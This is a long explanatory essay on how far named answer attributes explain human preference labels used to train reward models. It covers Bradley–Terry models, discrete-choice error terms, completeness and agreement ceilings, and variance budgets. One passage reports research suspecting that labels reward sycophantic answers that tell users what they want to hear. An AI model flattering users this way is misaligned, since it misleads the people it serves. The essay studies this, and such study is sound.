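# What quality attributes leave unexplained in human preference data

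## Preference labels, attributes and the unexplained remainder

Human preference data are records of which of two answers to the same question a person judged better. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these records in bulk and use them to train the models to give more of the kinds of answers people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good.

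Researchers study what drives these choices by scoring properties of an answer that they can state in words, such as length, correctness or politeness. They then test how well differences in these *attributes* predict which answer people picked. The attributes predict some of the choices but leave a large part unexplained. This *residual* may be inconsistency, which a developer would want to average away. It may also contain something that people value in common but nobody has written down. If so, language models could be learning it without anyone noticing. The difference matters because the usual training methods use the whole label, including the part the attributes don't explain.

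### From a choice to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert compares two short answers. Suppose the prompt, the text a user sends to the model, was "What is the capital of France?" Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The prompt and its two answers form a *preference pair*. An *annotator*, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary chatbot user, reads both answers and picks one, and the recorded choice is a *label*. In Lambert's example, the annotator picks B.

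How a company asks the question affects what the label records. Anthropic's early annotators rated pairs on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so someone who found the two answers equally good still had to favour one. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers during ordinary use, sometimes so close that, as Lambert remarks, the data are bound to be noisy. Most developers then reduce these responses to "chosen" and "rejected", which gives strong and slight preferences the same label.

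Paid annotators also work from written instructions, which companies seldom publish. OpenAI made an exception in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, releasing pages of guidance on how to rank answers for being helpful, truthful and harmless. Even with instructions, the buyer and vendor take time to work out what they want. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the goals and methods narrow.

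The labels go into a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score. The link between scores and choices is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the network, pair by pair, to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the labels people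 gave. After training on the Paris pair, B's score rises a little relative to A's, and the scores of answers that resemble B in the network's internal representation also tend to shift.

The method depends on that spillover. Statisticians had used the rule to rank players or teams that meet often, and chatbot leaderboards still use it that way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. In reward modelling, a given answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 results, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. The network therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, which it learns for itself.

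In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. When developers use a reward model, they optimise hard against a single score. According to Lambert, the things this score compresses include helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture, and the interface.

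### The attribute model

An *attribute model* keeps the Bradley–Terry rule and swaps the neural network for a short list of named properties. The idea is old. Sun and colleagues trace it to a 1973 extension by Springall, who wrote each competitor's score as a weighted sum of measured features. The problem then reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two sets of features:

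P(A preferred) = σ( Σ w_k (a_k − b_k) )

Here a_k and b_k are the scores of answers A and B on attribute k, w_k is that attribute's weight, and Σ means summing over all attributes. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. The model is attractive because people can read its weights, unlike the millions of parameters in a reward model, as claims about annotators that can be disputed, such as "correctness weighs three times as much as length".

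Take the Paris pair with two attributes and invented numbers. Measure length in tens of words, so that A scores 0.1 and B scores 1.0. Measure correctness from 0 to 1. A gets 1.0. B gets 0.8, because French governments have sat outside Paris at several points since 987, Vichy being the best known, and a strict fact-checker would take something off. Suppose that a fit to thousands of other pairs produced a weight of 3 for correctness and 1 for length. Then

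3 × (1.0 − 0.8) + 1 × (0.1 − 1.0) = 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43.

The model gives A a 43% chance and B 57%. Lambert's annotator chose B, the likelier answer. If a second annotator sees the same pair and chooses A, "Paris," the model gets that label wrong. No weights could predict both labels correctly, because the formula doesn't include who is choosing or when, and so gives both annotators the same probabilities.

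A single wrong prediction proves little. If 57% is the right probability, about 43 out of a hundred such labels should go the other way. The residual is the variation across a whole set of labels that a given list of attributes, combined in a given way, does not predict. It depends on that list, so adding a third attribute may shrink it. Finding out how far any model could shrink it requires separate measurements.

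### What the error term stands for

There is another way to write the same model, and it makes the gap easier to see. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, a textbook chapter on how people choose routes and means of transport, split the value U that a person attaches to an option into two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the part the analyst can compute, here the weighted sum of attributes, and ε is everything else. The person picks the option with the higher U. In the Paris pair, V is 3.1 for A and 3.4 for B, so when the second annotator chose A, A's ε must have exceeded B's by more than 0.3. If each option's ε is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, which gives exactly the attribute formula. The algebra does not specify what ε consists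 of, and psychologists and economists have given different answers.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone located it inside the judge. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting, and started from the observation that the same person gives different verdicts on the same pair on successive occasions. Each specimen sets off some process in the observer by which it seems more or less excellent, and this process, Thurstone wrote, "is not fixed. It fluctuates." An ambiguous specimen produces wide fluctuations and a clear one produces narrow ones. (Thurstone described them with the normal curve, where Bradley and Terry's rule implies the logistic; the two look much alike.)

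The theory concerned one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges a pair once, provided the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen. Annotators who disagree over whether a one-word answer is crisp or curt seem to be split in this way.

Economists attributed the uncertainty to the observer rather than the chooser. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's economics prize, contrasts the psychological view that choice is intrinsically probabilistic with McFadden's view that choice is deterministic and seems random only because the analyst lacks information. On McFadden's view, the second annotator had a definite reason for choosing "Paris" that the researcher did not record.

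Charles Manski sorted that ignorance into four sources in 1977, and Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire repeat the list. It carries over to preference pairs without much strain:

- unobserved attributes of the options, such as whether an answer stops once it has answered the question;
- unobserved taste variations, as when some people like short answers and others do not;
- measurement errors, for instance a fact-checker who gives B 0.8 for correctness where 1.0 was right;
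- proxy variables, such as a word count that stands in for how informative an answer is.

Measurement errors and proxies, which are unrelated to the annotators' thinking, are easy to overlook. When a score measures a listed attribute badly, part of that attribute's influence can remain in the residual.

How well a model fits the choices cannot show whether the psychologists or the economists are right. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that two different situations produce the same choice probabilities. In one, a single person draws a new set of values at random before every choice. In the other, an experimenter draws people at random from a population whose values differ but never change, and asks each of them once. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, add that it is often impossible to divide the randomness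 between chooser and analyst at all, since a chooser's misperception can look just like an analyst's bad measurement. Sun and colleagues find the same ambiguity in reward modelling, where the Bradley–Terry formula follows either from annotators with fixed individual biases or from chance in the comparison itself. Telling the two readings apart requires different data, such as the same pair shown to the same person twice, or to many people.

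The mixture may also differ from pair to pair. McFadden imagines people choosing between a bicycle and a pony, where their tastes for machines or animals decide the choice. Between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, those tastes cancel out and small leftover influences decide. If the same holds for answers, choices between near-identical answers will mostly reflect accidents of the moment, while choices between answers that differ in their whole approach will reveal more about the people choosing. *Dissecting the random component of utility* makes a compatible point about choice data in general, that unobserved differences between people are only one component of the unexplained variation, and its size is unlikely to be constant between people or within one person.

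### Candidate explanations of the residual

So why did the second annotator choose "Paris."?

An annotator may pick A over B only because they were tired, clicked on the wrong side, or found the answers about equal, and they might pick B tomorrow. This variation in one person's choices on the same pair from one time to another is called *occasion noise*, a newer name for Thurstone's fluctuation. If occasion noise made up the whole residual, there would be nothing further to learn from the residual, and developers would do better to pay for repeated labels and average them than to build reward models that try to fit every label.

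The annotators may instead differ in *taste*, a stable difference in preference between people who understand the task in the same way. One consistently likes short answers, while Lambert's annotator enjoys a bit of colour. A single reward model trained on their pooled labels would give both a compromise, and developers would have to either adapt the model to each user or decide whose taste counts.

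The two may also have understood the task differently. One may have pictured someone filling in a quiz, who would want only "Paris", and the other a curious traveller. Each might agree with the other's choice if they knew whom the other had in mind. Developers can't distinguish this from a difference in taste by looking at a single label, but the remedy is different. More labels of the same kind would only reproduce the confusion, so developers would need clearer instructions and prompts with more context, or a model that finds out what the user wants.

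An *unnamed shared criterion* is something that annotators respond to in common but that the attribute list leaves out. For example, most people might mark an answer down for including a doubtful date that nobody asked for. Length does not capture this, and correctness captures it only in part. The residual would then contain information about what people value, and a reward model could learn the criterion without anyone knowing. Developers would want to name it so that they could decide whether to train for it.

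The remaining possible explanation is that the attributes may be the right ones, but the formula combines them too simply. A weighted sum gives every extra ten words the same value, whether the answer has one word or a thousand, and whether or not the user wanted detail. McFadden noted that the terms in the sum can themselves be complicated functions of the data, so a researcher can add enough terms, such as the square of length or length multiplied by correctness, to approximate any smooth scoring rule as closely as desired. If adding such terms eliminated the residual, developers could describe what their labels reward using attributes they already have, and correct the reward model on that basis.

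Such repairs can only do so much, because every version of the formula still gives each answer one score. Suppose there is a third answer, C, "The capital of France is Paris," and one annotator ranks the three A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show that no set of scores can match it. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a two-thirds majority requires a lead of log 2, about 0.69 points, so the three leads would have to add up to 3 log 2, but the differences around any closed loop of scores add up to zero. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we pool people who differ in taste or in how they read the question.

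## How the unexplained share is measured

If an attribute model predicts 75% of labels correctly, the unexplained share could be a quarter, a half, or zero, depending on how the researcher measures the fit and what they compare it with.

### Four measures of the same fit

Take an invented set of preference pairs. In half of them one answer is clearly better liked, and 90% of annotators would choose it. In the other half the answers are close, and only 60% would choose the favourite. The favourite appears as answer A half the time. Now suppose an attribute model always identifies the favourite but can't tell clear pairs from close ones, so it gives every favourite a 75% chance. The best possible model would give 90% or 60%, depending on the pair. There are at least four common ways to compare the two:

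- *Accuracy* is how often the annotator chose the answer that the model rated likelier.
- *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here a positive case is a pair on which the annotator chose A, and the ranking goes by the probability the model gave to A.
- *Log-likelihood* depends on the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Its usual form is a loss, the average of −ln(that probability), which training a reward model minimises.
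- *Variance explained* codes a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and measures how much of the spread in these numbers the predictions account for.

| Measure | Guessing | Attribute model | Best possible model | Perfect prediction | Share of perfect | Share of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 1 | 50% | 77% |
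| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0 | 19% | 67% |
| Variance explained | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1 | 25% | 74% |

The labels and the model are the same in every row, yet the unexplained share ranges from 0% to 81%. Accuracy gives the lowest share because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. A researcher who reported accuracy alone would conclude that the attributes had captured everything, although they leave out whatever makes some pairs clearer than others. The other three measures reflect that omission but differ from each other, so residuals from two studies can be compared only if both used the same measure.

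### Completeness

The last two columns of the table come from one formula:

explained share = (model − guessing) / (best − guessing)

Economists call this ratio *completeness* when "best" means the best performance achievable with the same information. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because a theory's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the behaviour is. For example, 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting the direction of the stock market but dismal for predicting the position of a planet.

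In one example, people tried to imitate a coin by writing down strings of eight heads and tails, and the task was to predict the eighth from the first seven. Guessing gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The better of two psychological models reduced it to 0.2492, which is less than half of one percent of the way to zero. But people imitating a coin are trying to be unpredictable, and even the best achievable error was about 0.2441. The model achieved 14% of the possible reduction, so it was 14% complete. For predicting how people value lotteries, cumulative prospect theory, which lets people overweight small probabilities, left a large error of 67.38, compared with 103.81 for a naive rule. But the best achievable error was 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete, and information about the lotteries themselves could remove almost none of the remaining error.

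Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table to find the best achievable error. The table has one row for each combination of inputs, here the 128 possible strings of seven flips, and each row holds the average response to that combination in the training data. With enough responses per row (the coin data had about 164), no model that uses the same inputs can do better on new data.

For preference pairs, a researcher could build two such tables. The first would have a row for each combination of attribute scores, so pairs with the same differences in length and correctness would share a row. If this table predicted choices better than the attribute model, the gap would come from the weighted sum being too simple, not from the attributes themselves. The second would have a row for each pair. If it predicted better than the first, the prompts and answers would contain something relevant that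 the attribute scores don't capture. Fudenberg and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the coin strings. A table sorted only by the number of heads achieved 59% of the possible improvement, so the order of the flips accounted for the rest.

The unexplained share is hard to measure in most preference datasets because they contain only one label per pair. That leaves no repeated labels to average and no way to test how well one label predicts another.

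Completeness also depends on which cases a researcher includes. In a study of strategic games, one theory was 68% complete on games where no move was plainly bad, and 97% complete on games where one move was clearly best against an opponent who plays at random. A developer who discards close pairs before fitting an attribute model could likewise raise the model's explained share without learning anything new about the annotators.

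The ceiling on a model's accuracy also depends on its inputs. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted their lottery subjects into three groups by how they had valued a few other lotteries, the lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, although on a somewhat different test set. Part of what had looked like unpredictability was stable differences between people. A model given the pair and the annotator's identity therefore has a higher ceiling than a model given only the pair.

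A high explained share isn't always evidence for a theory, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests for this by drawing a theory's parameters from the range that earlier research considers plausible, without fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, while disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept 3%. A similar test for an attribute model would use weights fitted to another dataset. If the explained share then fell sharply, the weights would describe one batch of labels rather than what people generally prefer.

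### Reward models as comparators

When researchers lack repeated labels, they often use a neural network as the "best" in the formula. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures what a few nameable features explain as a share of what a black-box model predicts. This comparison is informative because the network processes the full text and can pick up properties that nobody listed. But the network's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues raise the same objection to machine-learning benchmarks in economics, which may themselves be incomplete to an unknown degree.

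*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about images, shows how much this matters. Ten paid professional designers, in two panels of five, compared posters, logos and other designs that AI models had generated. The researchers then tested how well various systems predicted the majority choice. The best of nine existing systems, a reward model trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images, agreed with the majority 54.3% of the time. A small network trained on the designers' own choices reached 58.3%. Widening that network or changing its regularisation made no real difference, so 58% looked like a limit. But the network reached 61.1% when it compared the two images directly instead of scoring each one alone.

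Suppose someone fitted an attribute model to these choices and it predicted 54% of them. Its explained share would be 93% against the existing reward model, 48% against the first trained network and 36% against the second. These shares are rough, because the figure for the existing model covers all pairs and the others cover only a held-out part. The designers and the attributes are the same in all three calculations. An explained share measured against a reward model therefore falls when someone trains a better one, and a high share can be a sign of good attributes or of a poor reward model.

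### From agreement to a ceiling

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate a ceiling that doesn't depend on any model. Suppose that annotators drawn at random choose answer A on some pair with probability p. Two of them, working independently, both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1−p)². They therefore agree with probability

p² + (1−p)²

The best a model can do is always predict the more popular answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1−p), where p is the probability that an annotator picks a given answer. If p is 0.8, this prediction is right 80% of the time, but two annotators agree only 68% of the time because either of them may choose the less popular answer.

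To go from one pair to a whole dataset, write d for the popular answer's lead, so that d is 0.6 when annotators split 80 to 20. The probability of agreement is then (1 + d²)/2 and the best accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Call the average agreement between two annotators B. (This B is a rate and has nothing to do with answer B.) It follows that the average of d² is 2B − 1. The ceiling needs the average of d, which agreement alone does not settle, but it does set limits. As d lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than d², so its average is at least 2B − 1. And the average of any quantity is at most the square root of its average square. Putting these into the formula for accuracy gives

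B ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2B − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, then B = 0.73 and 2B − 1 = 0.46. The square root of 0.46 is about 0.68, which puts the ceiling on predictive accuracy between 73% and 84%. The ceiling is 73% only if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. It is 84% if every pair has the same 84-to-16 split. Real datasets fall between these extremes, and a researcher needs more labels per pair to find out where.

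Many people have mistaken 73% agreement for a 73% cap on accuracy. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of how people and programs label the mood of tweets, was that agreement between annotators "approximates an upper bound" on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same claim in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors. They describe a team that collected a new dataset of word similarities partly because existing models had reached the agreement "ceiling" on the old ones.

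Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 of their labels scored 0.67 against the annotators on new items, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. These are F1 scores, which are close to accuracy for evenly divided labels like these. The formula above gives a ceiling between 58% and 70% when B = 0.58, and the regression came close to the top of that range. It often still beat the annotators when they had different thresholds or were more consistent. This advantage depended on the model having most of the relevant information, so an attribute model that lacks an important criterion could still fall below B.

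There is still a ceiling on accuracy, and it is low for close pairs. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers cases where the likelier label has a probability of about 0.6. Expected accuracy is then about 60% for both people and machines, and the chance of scoring over 80% on a hundred or more cases is near zero, so a test made up of such pairs could hardly distinguish an expert from a novice.

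The same argument applies to one person's consistency. Let W be within-person agreement, how often an annotator makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. The accuracy ceiling for a model that predicts that annotator's choices lies between W and (1 + √(2W − 1))/2. For W = 0.80, this gives 80% to 89%. A personalised model could predict an annotator's labels more accurately than the annotator's own earlier labels do.

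### Ceilings from small panels

One shortcut is to collect a handful of labels on each pair and treat the observed split as the true one, as Zhu and colleagues do. They report a "single-rater ceiling" of 0.741 and conclude that their trained model, which scores 0.611, could improve by about 13 points. They describe the ceiling as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the number of votes for the winning design by five, so it includes the designer's own vote in the majority.

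The paper's vote splits allow a correction. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. On a unanimous pair, each designer agrees with the other four. On a four-to-one pair, four designers out of five do. The trouble lies in the three-to-two pairs, where the published formula gives 0.6. If one of the three majority designers steps out, the other four are tied, and if one of the two minority designers steps out, the other four go against them three to one. Counting a tie as half a success gives 0.3, and the average becomes

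0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

The trained model's 0.611 is therefore about what a single designer achieves, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the model had to predict the majority choice of all five designers.

If five designers all flipped coins, the true ceiling would be 0.5, but the published formula would return 0.6875 because the winning design always gets at least three votes. The paper lists 0.625 for this case, which doesn't follow from its own vote distribution. Zhu and colleagues also report a ceiling of 0.767, which assumes perfect prediction on the lopsided pairs and guessing on the three-to-two pairs. With coin flips, that ceiling would also be 0.6875.

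The corrected 0.60 would not be a ceiling either, because a model can outdo a single designer. Two designers picked at random agree on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice between 58% and 69%. The ceiling is higher for predicting the majority of five, because a majority varies less than a single vote. If each pair had one option that 69.5% of designers preferred, a majority of five would choose it 83% of the time. So the researchers are probably right that the model has room to improve. Better evidence for this is that the model predicted only 65% of the unanimous choices, where the designers' preference is least in doubt.

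Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, set out to avoid this circularity for emotion labels. The main dataset, GoEmotions, consists of short texts that annotators labeled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", with about 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita randomly divided each text's annotators into two groups, then used one group's labels to estimate the lowest possible error, which is 1 minus the probability of the most common label, and the other's to score the classifier. No annotator's vote therefore counted in both steps. Inoshita also distinguished three easily confused targets, each with its own ceiling: a random annotator's label, the majority vote, and the full distribution of labels.

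Splitting the annotators removes the double counting but leaves even fewer labels to estimate from. Two annotators who agree on a text look unanimous, though a third might have disagreed, so simple counting makes people seem more predictable than they are. Statistical corrections for this give different results. With emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error on GoEmotions was 26% by simple counting and 39% by one standard correction. The classifier's own error was 39%. The irreducible share of that error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and on whether Inoshita first tried to filter out careless labels. A share of 0.38 suggests plenty of room for improvement, but a share above 1 is impossible because it would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible model. Inoshita treats such values as a warning sign, not as evidence of superhuman performance.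 The only claim that held under every variation was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

Average agreement is more dependable here than a ceiling estimated pair by pair. It requires only two labels on each of many pairs, and it is unbiased for a random sample of pairs and annotators because it doesn't require estimating the true split on any one pair. It gives an exact figure for variance but only a range for accuracy.

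### Dividing up the variance

Code each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If the order of the answers is random and nobody can declare a tie, the labels average zero and have a variance of 1. Now let m be one annotator's long-run average on a pair: 1 for someone who would always choose A, 0 for someone who would choose either equally often. Let μ be the average of m over all annotators. The variance then splits into three parts:

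1 = average of μ² + average of (m − μ)² + average of (1 − m²)

These are the preference that annotators share, each person's stable departure from it, and the scatter of a person's choices from one occasion to the next. Nobody can observe m or μ directly, but multiplying two labels on the same pair gets around this. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. For labels from two different annotators the average product is B − (1 − B) = 2B − 1, and because they choose independently it also equals the average of μ². For two labels from the same annotator the average product is 2W − 1, which equals the average of m². Subtraction gives the rest:

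| Part of the variance | Formula | With B = 0.65 and W = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 2B − 1 | 30% |
| Stable but personal | 2(W − B) | 30% |
| Occasion noise | 2(1 − W) | 40% |

Suppose an attribute model explains 20% of the variance in new labels from these annotators. Its inputs describe only the answers, so this 20% must be part of the 30% that comes from preferences the annotators share. The other 10% comes from shared preferences that the model's attributes don't capture. Of the remaining variance, personal preferences account for 30% of the total and noise for 40%.

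A paper could accurately report either that these attributes leave 80% of the variation unexplained or that they capture two-thirds of what any model could predict without knowing who is choosing. Half of the 80% is noise, and only an eighth of it could come from a shared criterion that nobody has named. Variance shares also tend to look smaller than accuracies. A well-calibrated model that explains 20% of the variance predicts between 60% and 72% of choices correctly, and no model without personal information could predict more than 77% of these annotators' choices.

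In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that, for a single pair of answers, different annotators disagree with each other more often than one annotator disagrees with themselves, and that the gap is exactly half the stable personal variance. They also prove that this variance can't be determined from one anonymous label per person, however many people take part. McFadden showed that choices that vary at random are indistinguishable from fixed differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota add a third situation to these two, in which annotators consider the answers equal and click one because the form requires it.

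### What the budget assumes

The budget assumes that an annotator's two labels on a pair are independent given their stable leanings. If annotators remember their earlier choices and repeat them, W is too high, and some of the noise is counted in the personal part. If they change their minds between the two sessions, W is too low, and the error runs the other way. Small errors matter because the formulas double them. If W were really 0.75 in the example, the personal part would fall from 30% to 20% and noise would rise from 40% to 50%. W is often estimated from few repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, reports 68% agreement over 75 repeated comparisons. The standard error of that figure is at least 5 points, which makes the standard error of the noise share at least 11 points.

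B and W also have to come from the same kinds of pairs and people. If a company repeats only easy pairs to check its annotators, W will be too high relative to B. A partial safeguard is that W can't be lower than B in a sound dataset, since the personal part would then be negative. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality Spanish labels.

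The order of the answers should be randomised again when a pair is repeated. Otherwise, an annotator who clicks the left-hand answer whenever they can't decide will seem to have a firm preference. With fresh randomisation, their choices on such pairs count as occasion noise. This is reasonable for someone who finds the answers equal, but the budget also counts as noise the choices of someone who can't compare them or would rather not answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that separating these cases from ordinary inconsistency requires a form that lets people abstain.

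Even when all these conditions hold, the parts don't match the candidate explanations of the residual one to one. The 10% that is shared but unnamed may reflect a criterion missing from the list, but attributes that were scored badly or combined too simply would produce the same result. The 30% that is personal includes taste, but also any stable difference in how people read the task, such as always picturing a quiz contestant rather than a curious traveller. Saravanan and colleagues say their own measure can also reflect either lasting values or merely different rubrics. With more repeats, researchers could estimate the personal part more precisely, but to learn which of these it contains, they have to vary the instructions or ask annotators what they took the question to mean.

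## Attributes chosen in advance

The most direct way to build an attribute model is to list beforehand what people might care about, rather than extract the attributes from the data as Movva and colleagues do. A researcher has people or a language model score each answer on the listed attributes, fits the weights to some of the labels, and checks how many of the remaining labels the model predicts. The result depends heavily on who does the scoring, and on whether a listed attribute is a property of the answer or just another way of asking which answer is better.

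### Twenty-four questions

Many of these models use HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 early preference pairs from Anthropic, with one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) fitted an attribute model to the helpfulness part because they suspected that the labels rewarded answers that tell users what they want to hear. They had Claude 2 brainstorm attributes, then grouped those with similar meanings into 24 questions (the main text says 23), such as which answer is more polite, more concise or more truthful. GPT-4 then served as an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It answered every question for each of 15,000 pairs with A, B or "similar", which became +1, −1 or 0 in a logistic regression.

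The regression predicted 71.3% of the labels on 1,000 held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had reached about 72%. The strongest single attribute raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56%, but four attributes of that strength, all favouring the same answer, would raise it to 72%.

With the reward model as comparator, the explained share is (71.3 − 50) / (72 − 50), or 97%. The evidence is too weak to conclude that two dozen plain questions capture nearly everything the network learned. With only 1,000 test pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 71.3% accuracy is almost three points, so the explained share could be anywhere from 84% to 110%. The researchers also used held-out accuracy to choose how strongly the regression favours small weights, which biases the 71.3% slightly upward.

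A more serious problem is that two models with the same accuracy can make errors on different pairs. If each gets about 28% of the labels wrong, they could in principle disagree on more than half of all pairs. The reward model could be missing things that the questions capture and detecting others that they don't. A researcher could test this by adding the reward model's score to the regression as a 25th attribute. If accuracy then rose well above 72%, the score would contain predictive information that the other 24 attributes lack.

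The regression achieves 97% of a reward model's performance but still explains only a modest part of the variance in the labels. If its probabilities are well calibrated, its accuracy of 71.3% means that it explains between 18% and 43% of that variance and leaves the rest as residual.

### Attributes that restate the preference

Some of the 24 questions ask about properties that a reader could recognise without deciding which answer is better. An answer can be funnier, more optimistic or written for a higher reading age and still be worse. Other questions come close to asking which answer is better. GPT-4 had to decide which answer was "better written", which was more relevant to the query, and which was more informative, meaning that it offered "useful, relevant, and interesting information". An annotator told to choose the more helpful answer looks for much the same qualities.

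Terms like these improve prediction without explaining much. In the Paris pair, for example, most people might prefer B because its extra detail makes the answer feel generous, a criterion that isn't on anyone's list. A model with only length and correctness would leave part of this preference in the residual. If the researcher adds the attribute "informative", a judge that has learned what people like will tend to give B the higher score, so the attribute will get a large weight and the residual will shrink. But the researcher still won't know what made B attractive, because the effect of the unnamed criterion is now part of a vaguely named attribute.

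It is unclear how much of the 71.3% accuracy depends on such broad terms. Sharma and colleagues tested how the weights change when an attribute is missing and found consistent trends. But when one broad term is removed, several others remain that could make up for it. A better test would remove all the broad terms together and measure how far the accuracy falls.

Some evidence suggests that it would fall a good deal. In a later dataset, annotators explained their choices in writing, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) used a language model to check each explanation against the same 24 attributes. The three most common were "informative" (64% of explanations), "well written" (38%) and "relevant" (37%). These three also come closest to restating the preference. People seem to use broad terms when they justify a choice, which makes such terms natural candidates for a list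 of attributes, though they reveal little about why people chose as they did.

### Later work on the same labels

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, included "helpfulness" itself as an attribute. They had a language model score each answer separately on 13 qualities, added the answer's length, and fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, helpfulness received the largest weight (0.246), followed by whether the answer had enough detail (0.235) and whether it was factual (0.187). The large weight on helpfulness is unsurprising, since both of their datasets consist of choices about helpfulness.

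They wanted to build a more robust reward model, and a broad attribute does no harm for that purpose. When they trained two copies on separate halves of the data, the copies' scores were much more consistent with each other than those of two conventional reward models, and about 500 pairs were enough to make them stable. They also used each model to pick the best of 16 answers and had Claude 2 compare the pick with a random answer from the same set. The picks won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and 59% with a conventional reward model. This shows that a short list can guide a language model well, as judged by another language model, but not how much of the human labels the list explains.

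*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) claims a much larger effect. It added four attributes of the answer to ten language models that already read the full text: length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and how similar it was in meaning to the prompt. On the full HH-RLHF dataset, the best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 72% to 83%. If this result holds up, 72% was far below the real limit, and four simple properties account for a large part of the residual.

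There are good reasons to be cautious about these accuracy gains. An answer's length and whether it is a refusal can already be determined from its text, so the attributes give a language model that processes the text little new information. They also barely distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra's plots show refusal rates of 72–73% for both groups, which is strangely high for a dataset full of ordinary questions and suggests that their detector was picking up something other than refusals. If the two rates differ by at most one point, a rule that chose by refusal and flipped a coin on ties would be right at most 50.5% of the time. Yet adding the refusal attribute raised accuracy by two points, and adding similarity, whose distributions are also nearly identical for the two groups, raised it by five.

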